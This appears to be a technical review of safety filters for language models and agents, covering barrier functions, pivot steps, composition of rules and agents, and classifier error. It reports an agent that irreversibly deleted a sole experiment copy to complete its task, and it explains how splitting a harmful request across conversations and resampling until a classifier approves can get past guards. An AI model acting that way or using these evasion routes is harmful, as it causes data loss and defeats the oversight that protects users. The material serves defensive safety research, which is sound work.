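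The method based on the Bellman equation predicted offensive answers well. On Llama2-7B it correctly classified 98% of the answers that turned out offensive and 75% of those that did not. A simpler version, which gave every token the label of the finished answer, scored 96% and 84%. The Bellman version raised its first correct alarm earlier, on average between the 7th and 12th token depending on the model, compared with the 10th to 29th for the simpler version. Its extra false alarms may result from its earlier alarms, because it looks for the worst point anywhere in the rest of the text.

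### A barrier for conversations

In NBF-LLM, Hu and colleagues treated each turn of a conversation as one step and represented every message and reply as an embedding. One small network learns how a state of 768 numbers changes with each new message, and another learns to predict the reply's embedding from that state. The training conversations came from three kinds of multi-turn attack on GPT-3.5-turbo, in which an attacker gradually approaches a harmful request. GPT-4o rated the harm of each reply from 1 to 5.

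A third network predicts that rating before the language model answers. Its score h(x, u), for a state x and a new message u, is the probability of an unsafe rating minus the probability of the most likely safe rating. A negative score means safe, which reverses the usual convention.

The equations treat the user's message as the control input. In an attack, though, the user chooses messages in order to cause harm, so they act on the system more as gusts of wind act on a drone than as a pilot's commands do. The filter's own choice is whether to let a message through. The barrier function takes the attacker into account by considering the worst message that could plausibly come next:

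φ(x) = max over u of h(x, u) + η,

where η is a safety margin. A state belongs to the safe set if φ(x) is negative, which means that no plausible message would draw out a harmful reply. The working filter does not search for that worst message. It scores the message that the user has sent and blocks it if h + η is zero or more.

To train the barrier, Hu and colleagues also needed to know at which turn a conversation stops being safe against every follow-up. That turn is unknown, so for part of the training loss they assumed that it comes within the last three turns. Assuming two turns instead of three raised the success rate of one attack on GPT-3.5-turbo from 13.5% to 44.5%.

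With η = 0.001, the filter cut the success rates of the three attacks on GPT-4o from 57–73% to 4–33%. The margins between blocked and allowed requests are very thin. In one conversation about heist films, the filter blocked a request to outline a heist, which scored 0.0002, but allowed a milder request for an example from a film, which scored −0.0009. For Llama 3 8B, raising η from 0 to 0.001 lowered attack success rates from 12–36% to 4–18%, but accuracy on MMLU fell from 64.5% to 46.7% because the filter blocked many ordinary questions.

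Hu and colleagues call a reply safe but non-invariant if it is harmless but some later message would inevitably lead to a harmful reply. The harm is inevitable only if the model has to answer that message. Their own filter can block the message, which keeps the conversation harmless.

### When the system can always stop

Suppose a model can end its text at any point, and a harmless text remains harmless once it has ended. From a harmless prefix x, the model can stop and keep the margin l(x), so V(x) is at least l(x). By the Bellman equation, V(x) is also at most l(x), so the two are equal. The recoverable set therefore equals the constraint set, and there are no pivot steps. Under these conditions, a value function cannot make the text safer than an accurate plain threshold.

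Looking further ahead can still make the text more useful. A filter that considers only the next token may let a model start an answer that it cannot finish without harm, and then have to cut it off. An answer that opens with "Here is how to get into your neighbour's house unnoticed" can stop or turn into a refusal, but it cannot harmlessly give the help it promises. If the aim is to finish a useful text without harm, some harmless prefixes already make that impossible, just as a car cannot reach the goal from some positions on the track. Pivot steps then exist again, although they force a choice between harm and a poor answer rather than making harm itself unavoidable.

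Text that is cut off can also cause harm. In the two-drug example, "take A, skip B" is safe for a patient who needs only A. If the text stops after "take A", the patient may keep taking B as well, and the combination is poisonous. A filter for text that may be cut off therefore has to score each prefix as if it were the final message, and ensure that a safe ending is still possible.

For agents, the assumption often fails because events continue after they stop acting. The cart has a pivot step only because the order goes through after the last removal. If the agent could decline to check out, an $84 cart would cost nobody anything. An agent that has shut down an old database and not yet started the new one cannot stop safely, because stopping leaves the service down. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) proposes that agents should selectively quit, and it scores safety and helpfulness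 over the whole sequence of actions and observations. This matters because quitting does not undo what the agent has already done.

Silence does not take back information that an agent has already sent. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) write in *SafetyDrift* that "You cannot unleak data or unsend an email." If a message is harmful in itself, the agent leaves the constraint set as soon as it sends the message. If the message becomes harmful only when someone combines it with information they already have, sending it can be a pivot step, after which silence does not prevent the harm.

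### Looking for the decisive step in agent runs

Several studies from 2026 try to locate the step that made an agent's run fail. Most of them study task failure, which need not be harmful, and their definitions only partly match that of a pivot step. *AgentRx* (2026) marks the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. *ReCast* (2026) defines an action in a failed run as a decisive error if the run succeeds when that action is replaced with a better one and the agent continues from there. It defines the root cause as the earliest decisive error.

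The root cause can come before the pivot step. Suppose the shopping agent removes the $12 item and then the $9 item, which leaves $70. If someone changes the first removal to the $30 item, and the agent then removes the $12 item, the total is $49 and the run succeeds. The first removal is therefore the root cause under the definition in *ReCast*. But the agent could still have met the budget after that removal by removing the $30 item next, so the second removal was the pivot step. The root cause may be more useful to someone trying to improve the agent, but a filter designed to interfere as little as possible has to identify the pivot step.

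In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs of command-line coding agents and marked when the decisive error occurred, when the run became unrecoverable and when the first visible sign of trouble appeared. The medians were about steps 7, 12 and 16, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. There was typically less time for a rescue than these figures suggest, because the median gap between the error and the loss of recoverability was only one step, and 39% of runs had no gap.

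As the researchers acknowledge, "unrecoverable" here means that they saw no recovery, not that none was possible. In one of their examples, an agent fails to enter the right folder at step 2 and builds a website in the wrong place. They judge that the run became unrecoverable at step 6, and the error message appears at step 23. Even then, the agent could presumably have moved the files. The label describes what this agent did, whereas the recoverable set depends on what any sequence of actions could achieve.

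Even this weaker property was hard to detect in time. Zhao and colleagues gave another language model the opening steps of 600 runs, half of them failures, and asked whether failure was already unavoidable in each. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught at most 29% of the runs that could no longer succeed, and its median warning time was zero steps. Giving the model the task's requirements raised the share it caught from 18% to 29%, since an agent that ignores an instruction can look competent to a monitor that hasn't been shown that instruction.

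### Runs without a turning point

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Annotators marked the first mistake in each run, defined as a step that sends the task away from any path that could still solve it. Agents still succeeded in 30.5% of the runs with a first mistake, so many of these mistakes were recoverable, even though the definition, taken literally, describes a pivot step for the task.

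About 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point. In a deterministic system with a known recoverable set, any failed run that started inside the set would have one, because it would have to leave the set at some step and could not return once failure was unavoidable. However, annotators do not know the recoverable set, and some tasks may have been beyond the agent from the start. Outcomes are also uncertain, so an agent's chance of success can fall gradually, for example from 90% to 70%, then to 45% and 20%, without any single step deciding the run.

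When outcomes are uncertain, engineers can set a threshold on the probability of harm. *ProbGuard* (2025) learns a Markov model, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one, and intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls too low. Dhodapkar and Pishori use a similar model and call a state a point of no return if the agent has more than an 85% chance of breaking a safety rule within five steps. Each state in their model records the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be reversed.

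These forecasts, like those of BRT-Align, are for an unsupervised agent, so harm may still be easy for a person to prevent after the agent passes a "point of no return". In the communication tasks, an agent that had reached only a mild level of risk had an 85.1% chance of a violation within five steps, but a person could reduce that chance to zero by blocking the outgoing email.

In a test on 72 runs, Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor caught 94.7% of violations, an average of 3.7 steps before they happened, with false alarms in 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6%, with false alarms in 38.2%. But the monitor may have succeeded mostly by detecting the type of task. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in violations, compared with 6 of the other 157. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task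 before it began would have caught 97% of the violations, with false alarms in 12% of the safe runs. The labels may also overcount violations, because they depend on which tools the agent used, not on whether it removed the sensitive details from its email.

### Stopping too early and too late

*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to labelling pivot steps for harm. Each of its 1,139 simulated agent runs has a turn at which the first sign of danger appears and a later trigger turn, after which continuing would cause irreversible harm. In one run, the sign is a tag that marks some files as critical, and the trigger is the agent's command to delete them without confirmation. A monitor reads the run turn by turn and should interrupt it at or after the sign but before the trigger.

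GPT-4o had the best score, 40.74%, but this score also requires the monitor to name the right kind of risk. On timing alone, GPT-4o stopped in the right interval in 68% of runs, too early in 31% and too late in less than 1%. Averaged over 16 models, 47% of interruptions were too early and 0.4% were too late. Every run in the benchmark leads to danger, so the results do not show how often the monitors would interrupt harmless work, though the early stops suggest they often would. The runs are also synthetic, and each contains a deliberately placed, visible warning.

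Harm can occur in a real run without any warning. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in the runs they audited. Of these, 75% were irreversible, and the agent had acknowledged no risk in 97%. In one run, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment, and then completed its task. The deletion caused immediate harm, so it was not a pivot step. It looked like one only because the final test measured whether the task was completed and not whether data was lost. A value function trained on that test would also have missed the loss, because it can predict only the harms that its margin measures.

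## Whether safe parts combine into a safe whole

Even a perfect detector of pivot steps would cover only one kind of harm in one run of one system. Real products combine many rules, many steps and often several agents. Engineers call safety compositional if it still holds when these parts are combined. The term covers three separate claims: that a system can obey several rules at once, that a series of safe steps makes a safe run, and that outputs or tools that are safe separately stay safe when combined.

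### Several rules at once

If one rule allows the states in set A and another allows those in set B, the two rules together allow the intersection of A and B. If A and B are convex, so is their intersection, because the segment between any two points in both sets also lies in both. SaP can therefore add a face for each new kind of harm and still have a polytope.

Unlike constraint sets, recoverable sets do not combine in this way. Suppose a car is parked 10 m from a wall on a single-lane road, and a truck with failed brakes is rolling towards it from behind. The driver can avoid the wall by staying put and the truck by driving forward, so the car is in the recoverable set for each danger, but no action avoids both. The recoverable set for two dangers together can therefore be smaller than the intersection of the two separate sets, so an engineer has to compute it for both dangers at once.

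Barrier conditions can conflict in the same way. If one barrier requires an input u ≥ 1 and another requires u ≤ −1, each condition has a solution, but no input satisfies both. *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* (Molnar and Ames, 2023) gives an exact test for such conflicts. Each condition is written as c + d·u ≥ 0. The conditions have a common solution unless they can be added with non-negative weights so that the d terms cancel and the c terms sum to a negative number. In this example, the conditions are −1 + u ≥ 0 and −1 − u ≥ 0, and adding them gives −2 ≥ 0, which is false.

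*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) proves that upper and lower limits on the same quantity never conflict if the controller can change that quantity freely. Suppose dy/dt = u and y must stay between 0 and 1. With the simplest barrier conditions, u must be between −y and 1 − y, which is always an interval of length 1. The proof extends to several quantities if the controller can influence each of them independently, but it does not cover limits on the input. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2022) shows that with such limits, each constraint can have a valid barrier function and the barriers can still be impossible to satisfy together.

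Filters for hidden states largely avoid this problem because they assume the controller can move the state in any direction and by any amount. In the 1,536 dimensions of Qwen2-1.5B's hidden states, the gradients of 14 barriers will almost always be linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, so a single movement can satisfy all 14 barriers. That movement may have to be large, though. If two gradients of length 1 point 179° apart, raising both scores by one unit takes a movement about 115 units long.

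A vector that satisfies every barrier also may not correspond to a text that satisfies every rule. Suppose a relative asks whether a patient may take drug A. One rule forbids approving A without a warning about drug B, which the patient already takes, and another forbids revealing the patient's prescriptions. Approving A would break one of these rules, with or without the warning. Answering "Please ask the pharmacist" would break neither. If all the rules permit the same fallback, the system can always obey them together, though the fallback may be less useful than a direct answer.

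### Merging scores

Solving for many constraints at every token is slow, so BarrierSteer, the method that Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) introduced, first merges its barriers into one score. The exact merged score would be the lowest of the separate scores, since a state is safe only if all of them are non-negative. But the lowest score has a kink wherever two scores tie, and barrier functions have to be smooth. Tran and colleagues therefore use a smooth substitute from Molnar and Ames, called log-sum-exp:

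h = −(1/β)·ln(e^(−βh₁) + … + e^(−βh_N)),

where N is the number of barriers and β sets how closely h follows the lowest score.

Molnar and Ames prove that the merged score h is never above the lowest of the N scores and at most (ln N)/β below it. Merging can therefore make a safe state look unsafe, but not the reverse. For example, with β = 1, two safe scores of 0.5 merge into about −0.19, which counts as unsafe.

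The error can be large enough to leave no safe states. For example, the quantity y has to stay between 0 and 1, and its two scores are y and 1 − y. The merged score is highest at the midpoint, where both scores are 0.5. With β = 1, this maximum is −0.19, so the merged safe set is empty, even though the two separate conditions always have a common solution. With β = 10, the maximum is 0.43 and the merged set covers almost the whole interval.

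Some rules allow alternatives, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. The exact merged score is then the highest of the individual scores, but the smooth version overestimates it and can be positive even when every alternative is unsafe. For example, two scores of −0.5 with β = 1 merge into +0.19. Subtracting (ln N)/β from the smooth score removes this risk.

Merging 60 barriers cut the time per corrected token to 8.8 milliseconds, from 275 milliseconds for a program that enforced every constraint separately.

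Tran and colleagues tested composition on Qwen2-1.5B with a separate barrier for each of 14 categories of harm. They compared several ways of combining the barriers on 1,120 new prompts from all the categories.

| Barriers in use | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 22.8% |
| One at a time, average of the 14 | 4.7% |
| The two most violated at each token | 10.6% |
| All 14, enforced separately | 1.8% |
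| All 14, merged with β = 0.01 | 0.9% |
| All 14, merged with β = 1 | 4.3% |
| All 14, merged with β between 2 and 50 | 7.6–9.0% |

Merging gave the best result, but probably not by enforcing the intersection accurately. A larger β brings the merged set closer to the true intersection, yet with β of 2 or more, all 14 barriers together stopped less harm than a single barrier did on average. With β = 0.01, merging 14 equal scores gives a score 264 lower than each of them. Training doesn't reward raising a safe state's score above zero, so scores in the hundreds are unlikely. The program therefore presumably treated nearly every hidden state as unsafe and pushed hard at every token.

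The test did not measure how much this caution worsened the model's answers to harmless requests. A different experiment, on Gemma-2-9B, suggests that it can worsen them a lot. Lowering β from 100 to 1 reduced accuracy on MMLU from 71.0% to 44.3%, while the nine familiar attacks failed every time at both settings.

The 14 barriers also overlapped heavily. Each one alone cut harmful answers across all categories to between 3% and 7%, and the one trained on defamation was the most effective. Combining them is therefore a weaker test of composition than combining 14 unrelated rules would be.

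### A series of safe steps

Safety carries over from each step to the next by induction, because a run that starts in a forward-invariant set never leaves it. This requires the filter to check each step against the recoverable set, not just the constraint set, and the state to include everything from the past that still affects safety.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a rule that forbids a program from writing to the network after it has read from a file. Each action is allowed on its own, so a filter that looks at one action at a time must either permit both or ban one completely. Adding one bit to the state to record whether the program has read a file lets the filter enforce the rule exactly.

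Step-by-step checks cannot enforce every rule. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a property as the set of runs that obey a rule. They call it a safety property if every run that breaks the rule has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. "The text never contains a working password" is a safety property, because once the password has appeared, nothing written later removes it. A liveness property is one that any finite beginning can still go on to satisfy. "A warning eventually follows" is a liveness property, because the warning can always come later. Requiring the warning within 50 words turns the rule into a safety property.

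If texts have a maximum length, every rule about a single text is a safety property, because any violation is final once the text ends. That may be too late for someone reading the text as it appears. The definition requires an identifiable point at which the violation becomes final, but that point can come after the harm.

Alpern and Schneider also show that joining two safety properties with "and" or "or" gives another safety property. So rules about single runs combine well, as long as the checker has access to the whole run.

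### What no single conversation can show

Clarkson and Schneider use the term hyperproperties for rules that concern several runs at once. One example is a one-second limit on a system's average response time over all runs. A slow run may be acceptable if most others are fast, so we can't judge it without looking at the other runs. A limit on a model's average harm is the same kind of rule.

Secrecy gives a less obvious case. A program that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit can output either 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the rule that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A program that always outputs the secret bit breaks this rule, yet each of its runs is also a possible run of the first program. A checker that judges runs one by one therefore cannot approve every run of the first program without also approving every run of the second.

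Suppose a system stores a secret in k pieces, all of which are needed to reconstruct it, and each run reveals one piece, so no single run reveals the secret but k runs together can. Someone can split up a harmful request in the same way, by dividing a forbidden question into parts that look innocent, asking them in separate conversations and combining the answers. A guard that checks one conversation at a time will approve every part, and each approval may even be correct, because most people who ask any one of the parts mean no harm.

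Clarkson and Schneider prove that checking can still work if k runs are always enough to show a violation. They treat k runs as one larger run, whose state lists the current states of all k. The rule then becomes an ordinary safety property of the larger system, and the induction argument applies again. The drawback is that the number of combinations grows quickly with k. A thousand conversations contain 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. If an attacker can divide a request into any number of parts, no fixed k covers every case.

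### Safe abilities that enable a dangerous one

Agents and tools can also combine within a single run. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, models a system as a set of capabilities, such as searching for flights or reading a customer's profile. Rules specify which capabilities together make another one available. A program starts with a given set and applies the rules until they add nothing new. The starting set is safe if the final set contains no forbidden capability.

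Three capabilities are enough to make two safe agents unsafe together. For example, one agent can read private records and another can email outsiders. Leaking records is forbidden and requires both abilities, so neither agent can do it alone, but together they can. Spera proves that two safe sets of capabilities can have an unsafe union. This requires at least one rule under which gaining a capability has more than one precondition. If every rule had just one, the agents could gain no capability together that one of them couldn't gain alone.

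Removing capabilities from a safe set always leaves a safe set, because having fewer capabilities never makes more rules apply. The intersection of two safe sets is therefore safe. The boundary consists of the minimal unsafe sets, which become safe if any one capability is removed. A combination of agents is unsafe exactly when their joint capabilities contain one of these sets.

A system's capabilities can be represented as a point with one coordinate per capability, equal to 1 if the system has it and 0 if not. In the example, the two agents are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the condition a + b ≤ 1 separates the safe sets from the unsafe one at (1, 1). In general, for each minimal unsafe set with m members, the coordinates of those members must add up to at most m − 1. The safe sets are then exactly the points with coordinates 0 and 1 that lie inside a polytope.

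This safe region is convex, but that does not make combining safe agents safe. Convexity guarantees that the average of the safe points (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is (0.5, 0.5), is also safe. Combining agents instead takes the larger value of each coordinate, which gives the unsafe point (1, 1). The polytope can also have many faces, since twenty capabilities can have up to 184,756 minimal unsafe sets. Spera lists recognizing a minimal unsafe set among the computationally hard problems, but checking any given set is easy. A program applies the rules once to the whole set and once to each version with one item missing. Finding all the minimal unsafe sets is harder, and for ordinary text nobody has a list of the rules.

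Spera presents the contribution as applying existing ideas to AI agents, and says the mathematics is not new. Similar results already existed in logic programming and in the theory of concurrent systems, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine permissions.

Spera examined 900 sequences of tool use from two public data sets to find out how common joint preconditions are. In 42.6% of them, at least one step needed several earlier capabilities together, as when a price comparison needs both a list of flights and a list of hotels. The theorem's precondition is therefore common, at least in these two data sets. These dependencies are mostly part of ordinary tool use, so the figure does not measure how often combinations cause harm. An automatic rule identified many of the dependencies, and a planned replication on two further data sets had not yet produced results.

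### Components that passed their tests separately

In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for actual failures of this kind. They studied agents that improve themselves by updating the software around the language model, which includes its memory, instructions, reusable skills and tools. In their introductory example, one update adds Bob to a group of authorised people, and another lets that group use a bank account. Neither update alone changes anything important, but together they give Bob access to the account.

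For each pair of updates, the researchers ran the agent with neither update, with each one alone and with both. They counted a failure only if the agent was safe in the first three cases, each update alone left it able to do its task, and the violation appeared with both. For triples, all single updates and all pairs also had to be safe. The updates came from established self-improvement methods, not from an attacker.

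| Benchmark | Pairs unsafe only together | Triples unsafe only together | Unsafe pairs left with a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22 of 157 | 15 of 138 | 2 of 157 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 | Too few to test | 0 of 11 |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 | 3 of 578 | 1 of 1,243 |

The 18 unsafe triples matter most for the theory, because testing every pair would have missed them. The rates mean little outside the experiment. All the AgentDojo cases come from 60 versions of one request to calculate a refund, and the same new tool appears in every pair, so the 22 failures may have few separate causes. Zhang and colleagues say they did not aim to estimate how common such failures are in deployed systems.

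Testing every combination in advance soon becomes impractical. With three types of component and 10 versions of each, there are 1,300 combinations of two or three components of different types. With 100 versions of each, there are more than a million. The researchers' monitor keeps a list of combinations that might matter. After each update, it uses a language model to help extend the list. When all members of a listed combination are active, the monitor checks the agent's next action before it takes effect. It checked between 20% and 34% of actions and added 20 to 33 seconds per task, compared with 81 to 140 seconds for checking every action. Because the monitor checks an action together with everything active at that moment, the state it uses includes the interaction that separate tests leave out.

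### Keeping a running total

A system can often restore composition by keeping a running total in its state. Differential privacy, a standard method for publishing statistics about personal data, does this with a privacy budget. The system adds random noise to every answer, so that including or leaving out one person's data changes the probability of any answer by at most a known factor. If the factor is 1.105 for each answer, it is at most 1.105¹⁰, or about 2.7, for all ten answers in a series of ten. The logarithms of the factors add up, here from 0.1 per answer to 1 for all ten, even if the questioner chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. The system subtracts each answer's logarithm from the budget and declines any question whose logarithm would exceed what is left.

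In this arrangement, the state includes the remaining budget r, and the safe set r ≥ 0 is convex. Declining a question uses none of the budget, so every state with r ≥ 0 is recoverable and there are no pivot steps. Checking each answer against the remaining budget is therefore enough to protect the whole series.

Bounds on information leakage add up in a similar way. A yes-or-no answer can at most double someone's chance of guessing a secret. If the secret is a random six-digit code, ten such answers raise the chance from one in a million to at most 1,024 in a million, whatever the questions are. But the bound depends on the number of possible answers. There are so many possible paragraphs of free text that the bound is useless, since even one sentence can reveal the whole code.

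A running total can also track the probability of harm. If each step has at most a 0.01% chance of causing harm, whatever happened before it, the chance of harm over 500 steps is at most 5%.

For harmful knowledge, the difficulty is measuring how much risk each answer adds. Differential privacy can quantify the privacy loss from each answer because engineers choose the amount of noise. No comparable unit exists for how much a paragraph contributes to a dangerous plan, and the contribution depends on what the reader already has. In Spera's model, either of two capabilities may contribute nothing on its own but complete the forbidden one if the other is already present.

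Even if we know every dangerous combination, a single limit on the total can be too crude. Suppose we give each piece of information a weight and block any combination whose weights add up to more than 1. Pieces A and B are dangerous together, and so are C and D, but every other pair is harmless. To block the dangerous pairs, the weights of A and B must add up to more than 1, and so must those of C and D, so all four add up to more than 2. But to allow the harmless pairs A with C and B with D, each pair must add up to at most 1, so all four add up to at most 2. No weights meet both requirements, so any single limit that blocks the dangerous pairs also blocks a harmless one. Two separate limits, one for each dangerous pair, solve the problem, just as the polytope of safe capability sets needs a face for each minimal unsafe set.

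The alternative is to keep a record of what the system has already revealed and to judge each new answer together with that record. This avoids giving each answer its own risk score, but it needs a judge that can recognise a dangerous combination, and the provider must store more about its users. The record also covers only what the provider can connect to one person. Someone who uses two accounts, or gets half of the answers from another company's model, starts with a clean record each time. A single record for all users would cover people with several accounts, but the system would then refuse harmless questions because strangers had already asked related ones.

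## The gap between the safety score and harm

Every guarantee described so far applies to a score, not to harm itself. A barrier condition would keep h non-negative just as reliably if h had nothing to do with harm. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own filter, and Tran and colleagues state that BarrierSteer's guarantee holds only if the learned barriers capture the intended safety property.

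### How a margin absorbs errors

Singh and colleagues give a rule for carrying a guarantee from one score to another. Their filter needs a smooth classifier, but many real classifiers have kinks, so an engineer would have to run the filter on a smooth copy. Suppose the copy's score differs from the original's by at most η at every point, and the filter keeps the copy's score at or above ε. Then

original score ≥ copy's score − η ≥ ε − η.

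With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.04, the original score is at least 0.06. Raising η to 0.15 means the score could fall to −0.05, so the guarantee no longer holds.

If harm had a true score on the same scale, the same subtraction would extend the guarantee from the classifier to harm. The errors would add, so if the copy is within 0.04 of the original classifier and the classifier is within 0.2 of the true score, the filter has to enforce a margin above 0.24. Only errors that overstate safety matter here, because a classifier that is too strict makes the filter intrusive but not dangerous. An engineer can bound the copy's error by comparing it with the original, since both are known functions. Bounding the classifier's error is harder because it requires knowing how harmful every reachable text is, which is what the classifier was supposed to estimate.

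### Why test accuracy does not supply the bound

The rule requires η to hold at every point the system can reach, while test accuracy is an average over a sample. Suppose a classifier gets 9,999 of 10,000 test texts right and gives the remaining one a score of 0.9 when its true score is −0.9. The accuracy is 99.99%, but η is at least 1.8, and no margin on a scale from −1 to 1 is large enough to cover that error.

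Even a perfect test result would not rule out serious harm. If the classifier makes no mistakes on 10,000 texts, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above about 0.03% on texts drawn the same way. This doesn't limit how serious the rare errors could be. A filter or an attacker may also lead the model to texts that such a sample would almost never contain.

Extending a safety result from tested points to untested ones requires a limit on how fast the outcome can change between them. *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026) describes a check that uses such a limit for changes to a system's parameters. If a known setting is safe by a margin m, and moving the parameters by one unit changes the outcome by at most L, then every setting closer than m/L to it is also safe. With m = 0.5 and L = 10, any setting less than 0.05 away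 needs no further tests.

For text, the same check approves almost nothing. Suppose harm runs from 0 to 1 with the limit at 0.5, and distance is the number of changed words. Changing one word turns "withhold the drug" into "administer the drug", which can raise the harm from 0 to 1, so L is at least 1 per word. The safe ball around a harmless text then has a radius of at most half a word and contains only the text itself. Measuring distance in an embedding space might allow a larger ball, but we would need to prove a value of L for that space. Frias's reversed instructions barely moved in embedding space, which suggests that L would be large.

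### How misses add up

Call it a miss when the classifier approves a harmful step. If each step has a 0.1% chance of a miss and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Even at the 0.03% that the spotless test could not rule out, the figure is 26%.

If the classifier's errors are not independent, the chance that a run contains a miss can be lower or higher than independence would predict. Suppose the classifier has a blind spot that affects 1% of conversations, and it misses 10% of steps in those and none elsewhere. The average is still 0.1% per step, but only about 1% of conversations contain a miss. Now suppose instead that every thousand-step run includes one operation that the classifier always misjudges, at an unpredictable moment. The average is again 0.1%, but every run contains a miss. Without knowing how the errors depend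 on one another, we can conclude from the average only that the probability of a miss in a run is between 0.1% and 100%. Clustering also offers little protection against an attacker who finds the blind spot, because they can stay in it, and a thousand steps there are almost certain to include a miss.

A designer could make the classifier stricter over time, so that the expected number of misses stays finite however long the system runs. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) derives a limit on this approach for a gate that approves or rejects successive changes to a system. If δₙ is the chance that the gate approves an unsafe change at decision n, its chance of approving a safe one is at most C·δₙ^β, where β is below 1 and both constants depend on how much safe and unsafe changes resemble each other. As δₙ falls toward zero, the gate therefore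 has to reject almost all safe changes too. For example, with δₙ = 0.01/n², C = 10, β = 3/4, and one safe and one unsafe proposal at each decision, the gate approves on average 0.016 unsafe changes and at most 0.83 safe ones over an endless series.

The theorem assumes that any safe change could look the same to the classifier as some unsafe one. This doesn't always hold for a text filter. If "Please ask the pharmacist" is harmless in every situation the system encounters, the filter can approve it every time without risk. The theorem is also about systems that run forever, and a small fixed miss rate can be acceptable in a product that runs for a limited time. Still, the theorem shows that raising the threshold can't replace improving the score.

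### Filters that search for approval

So far, we have assumed that the steps don't depend on the classifier's mistakes. But many filters keep generating drafts until the classifier approves one. For example, a classifier might correctly label 99% of harmful drafts and 99% of harmless ones. One program could show the first draft if the classifier approves it and otherwise refuse to answer, while another could resample until the classifier approves a draft.

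| Harmful share of drafts | Harmful answers, one draft or refusal | Harmful answers, resampling | Drafts needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10% | 0.11% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 0.50% | 1.0% | 2 |
| 99% | 0.99% | 50% | 51 |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 91% | 91 |

For ordinary prompts, the two programs hardly differ. Under an attack that makes nearly all drafts harmful, the program that refuses still gives a harmful answer at most 1% of the time, while the one that resamples usually returns a harmful draft that the classifier wrongly approved. More computation does not help, because every approved draft is equally likely to be harmful.

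*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect with computer programs instead of harmful text. Language models wrote solutions to coding problems until one passed a standard set of tests, and a much larger set of tests then identified the faulty programs that had passed. Weaker models produced more of these faulty programs, and some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited resampling. The paper also gave each correct program a value of 1 and each faulty one a penalty. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because the problems that took many attempts were the hard ones, on which a passing program was more likely to be faulty. For weak models and high penalties, the best number was zero.

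Choosing the highest-scoring draft makes the selection even stronger. Suppose 1% of drafts fool the classifier into giving them the top score. A program that picks the highest-scoring draft will then pick a misjudged one 9.6% of the time from ten drafts and 63% of the time from a hundred. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item. The paper proves that, for a broad class of selection methods, the true quality of the chosen answers either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or changes direction once. In the typical bad case, quality rises and then falls while the score keeps rising. The paper proposes stopping near the peak in quality, by drawing fewer drafts or choosing among them partly at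 random. Finding that peak requires a sample of answers with both scores and true ratings.

A threshold filter treats all approved drafts alike, so it does not favour those whose scores most overstate their safety. Filters for hidden states are more vulnerable to errors in the score, because SaP and BarrierSteer follow the classifier's gradient through thousands of dimensions, and a movement that raises the score does not necessarily make the resulting text safer.

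### Unfamiliar prompts and attacks

An error rate is also specific to the material it was measured on. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) tested how well safety boundaries among hidden states carry over to new material. They used nine models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters and seven collections of safe and unsafe prompts. They recorded every layer's hidden state at the end of each prompt and computed three kinds of score from it. The first compares the state's distances to the average safe and average unsafe states, the second compares its distances to the nearest safe and unsafe examples, and the third uses a flat boundary fitted to separate the two groups. A small classifier then combined the scores from all layers. In the main test of transfer, they trained on six collections and tested on the seventh.

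The table gives the probability that the classifier ranks a random unsafe prompt as more dangerous than a random safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. The three hard collections contain real users' messages and examples that people labelled. The last column gives the share of unsafe prompts the classifier catches when it wrongly flags 5% of safe ones.

| Score used | All seven collections, familiar | Three hard ones, familiar | Three hard ones, unseen | Caught in unseen hard ones |
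|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to averages | 0.883 | 0.836 | 0.837 | 37.5% |
| Nearest examples | 0.942 | 0.858 | 0.789 | 20.2% |
| Fitted flat boundary | 0.950 | 0.881 | 0.825 | 33.8% |
| All three combined | 0.955 | 0.883 | 0.821 | 29.1% |

The combined classifier drops from 0.955 to 0.821, with roughly half of the drop due to the prompts being harder and half to their being unfamiliar. The fitted boundary is far better than assigning each output to the nearer of two averages on familiar material, but slightly worse on unseen hard material, where the averages method performs as well as before. That method also produces a flat boundary, so flatness doesn't explain the fitted boundary's decline. The fitted boundary probably relies on differences specific to the training collections.

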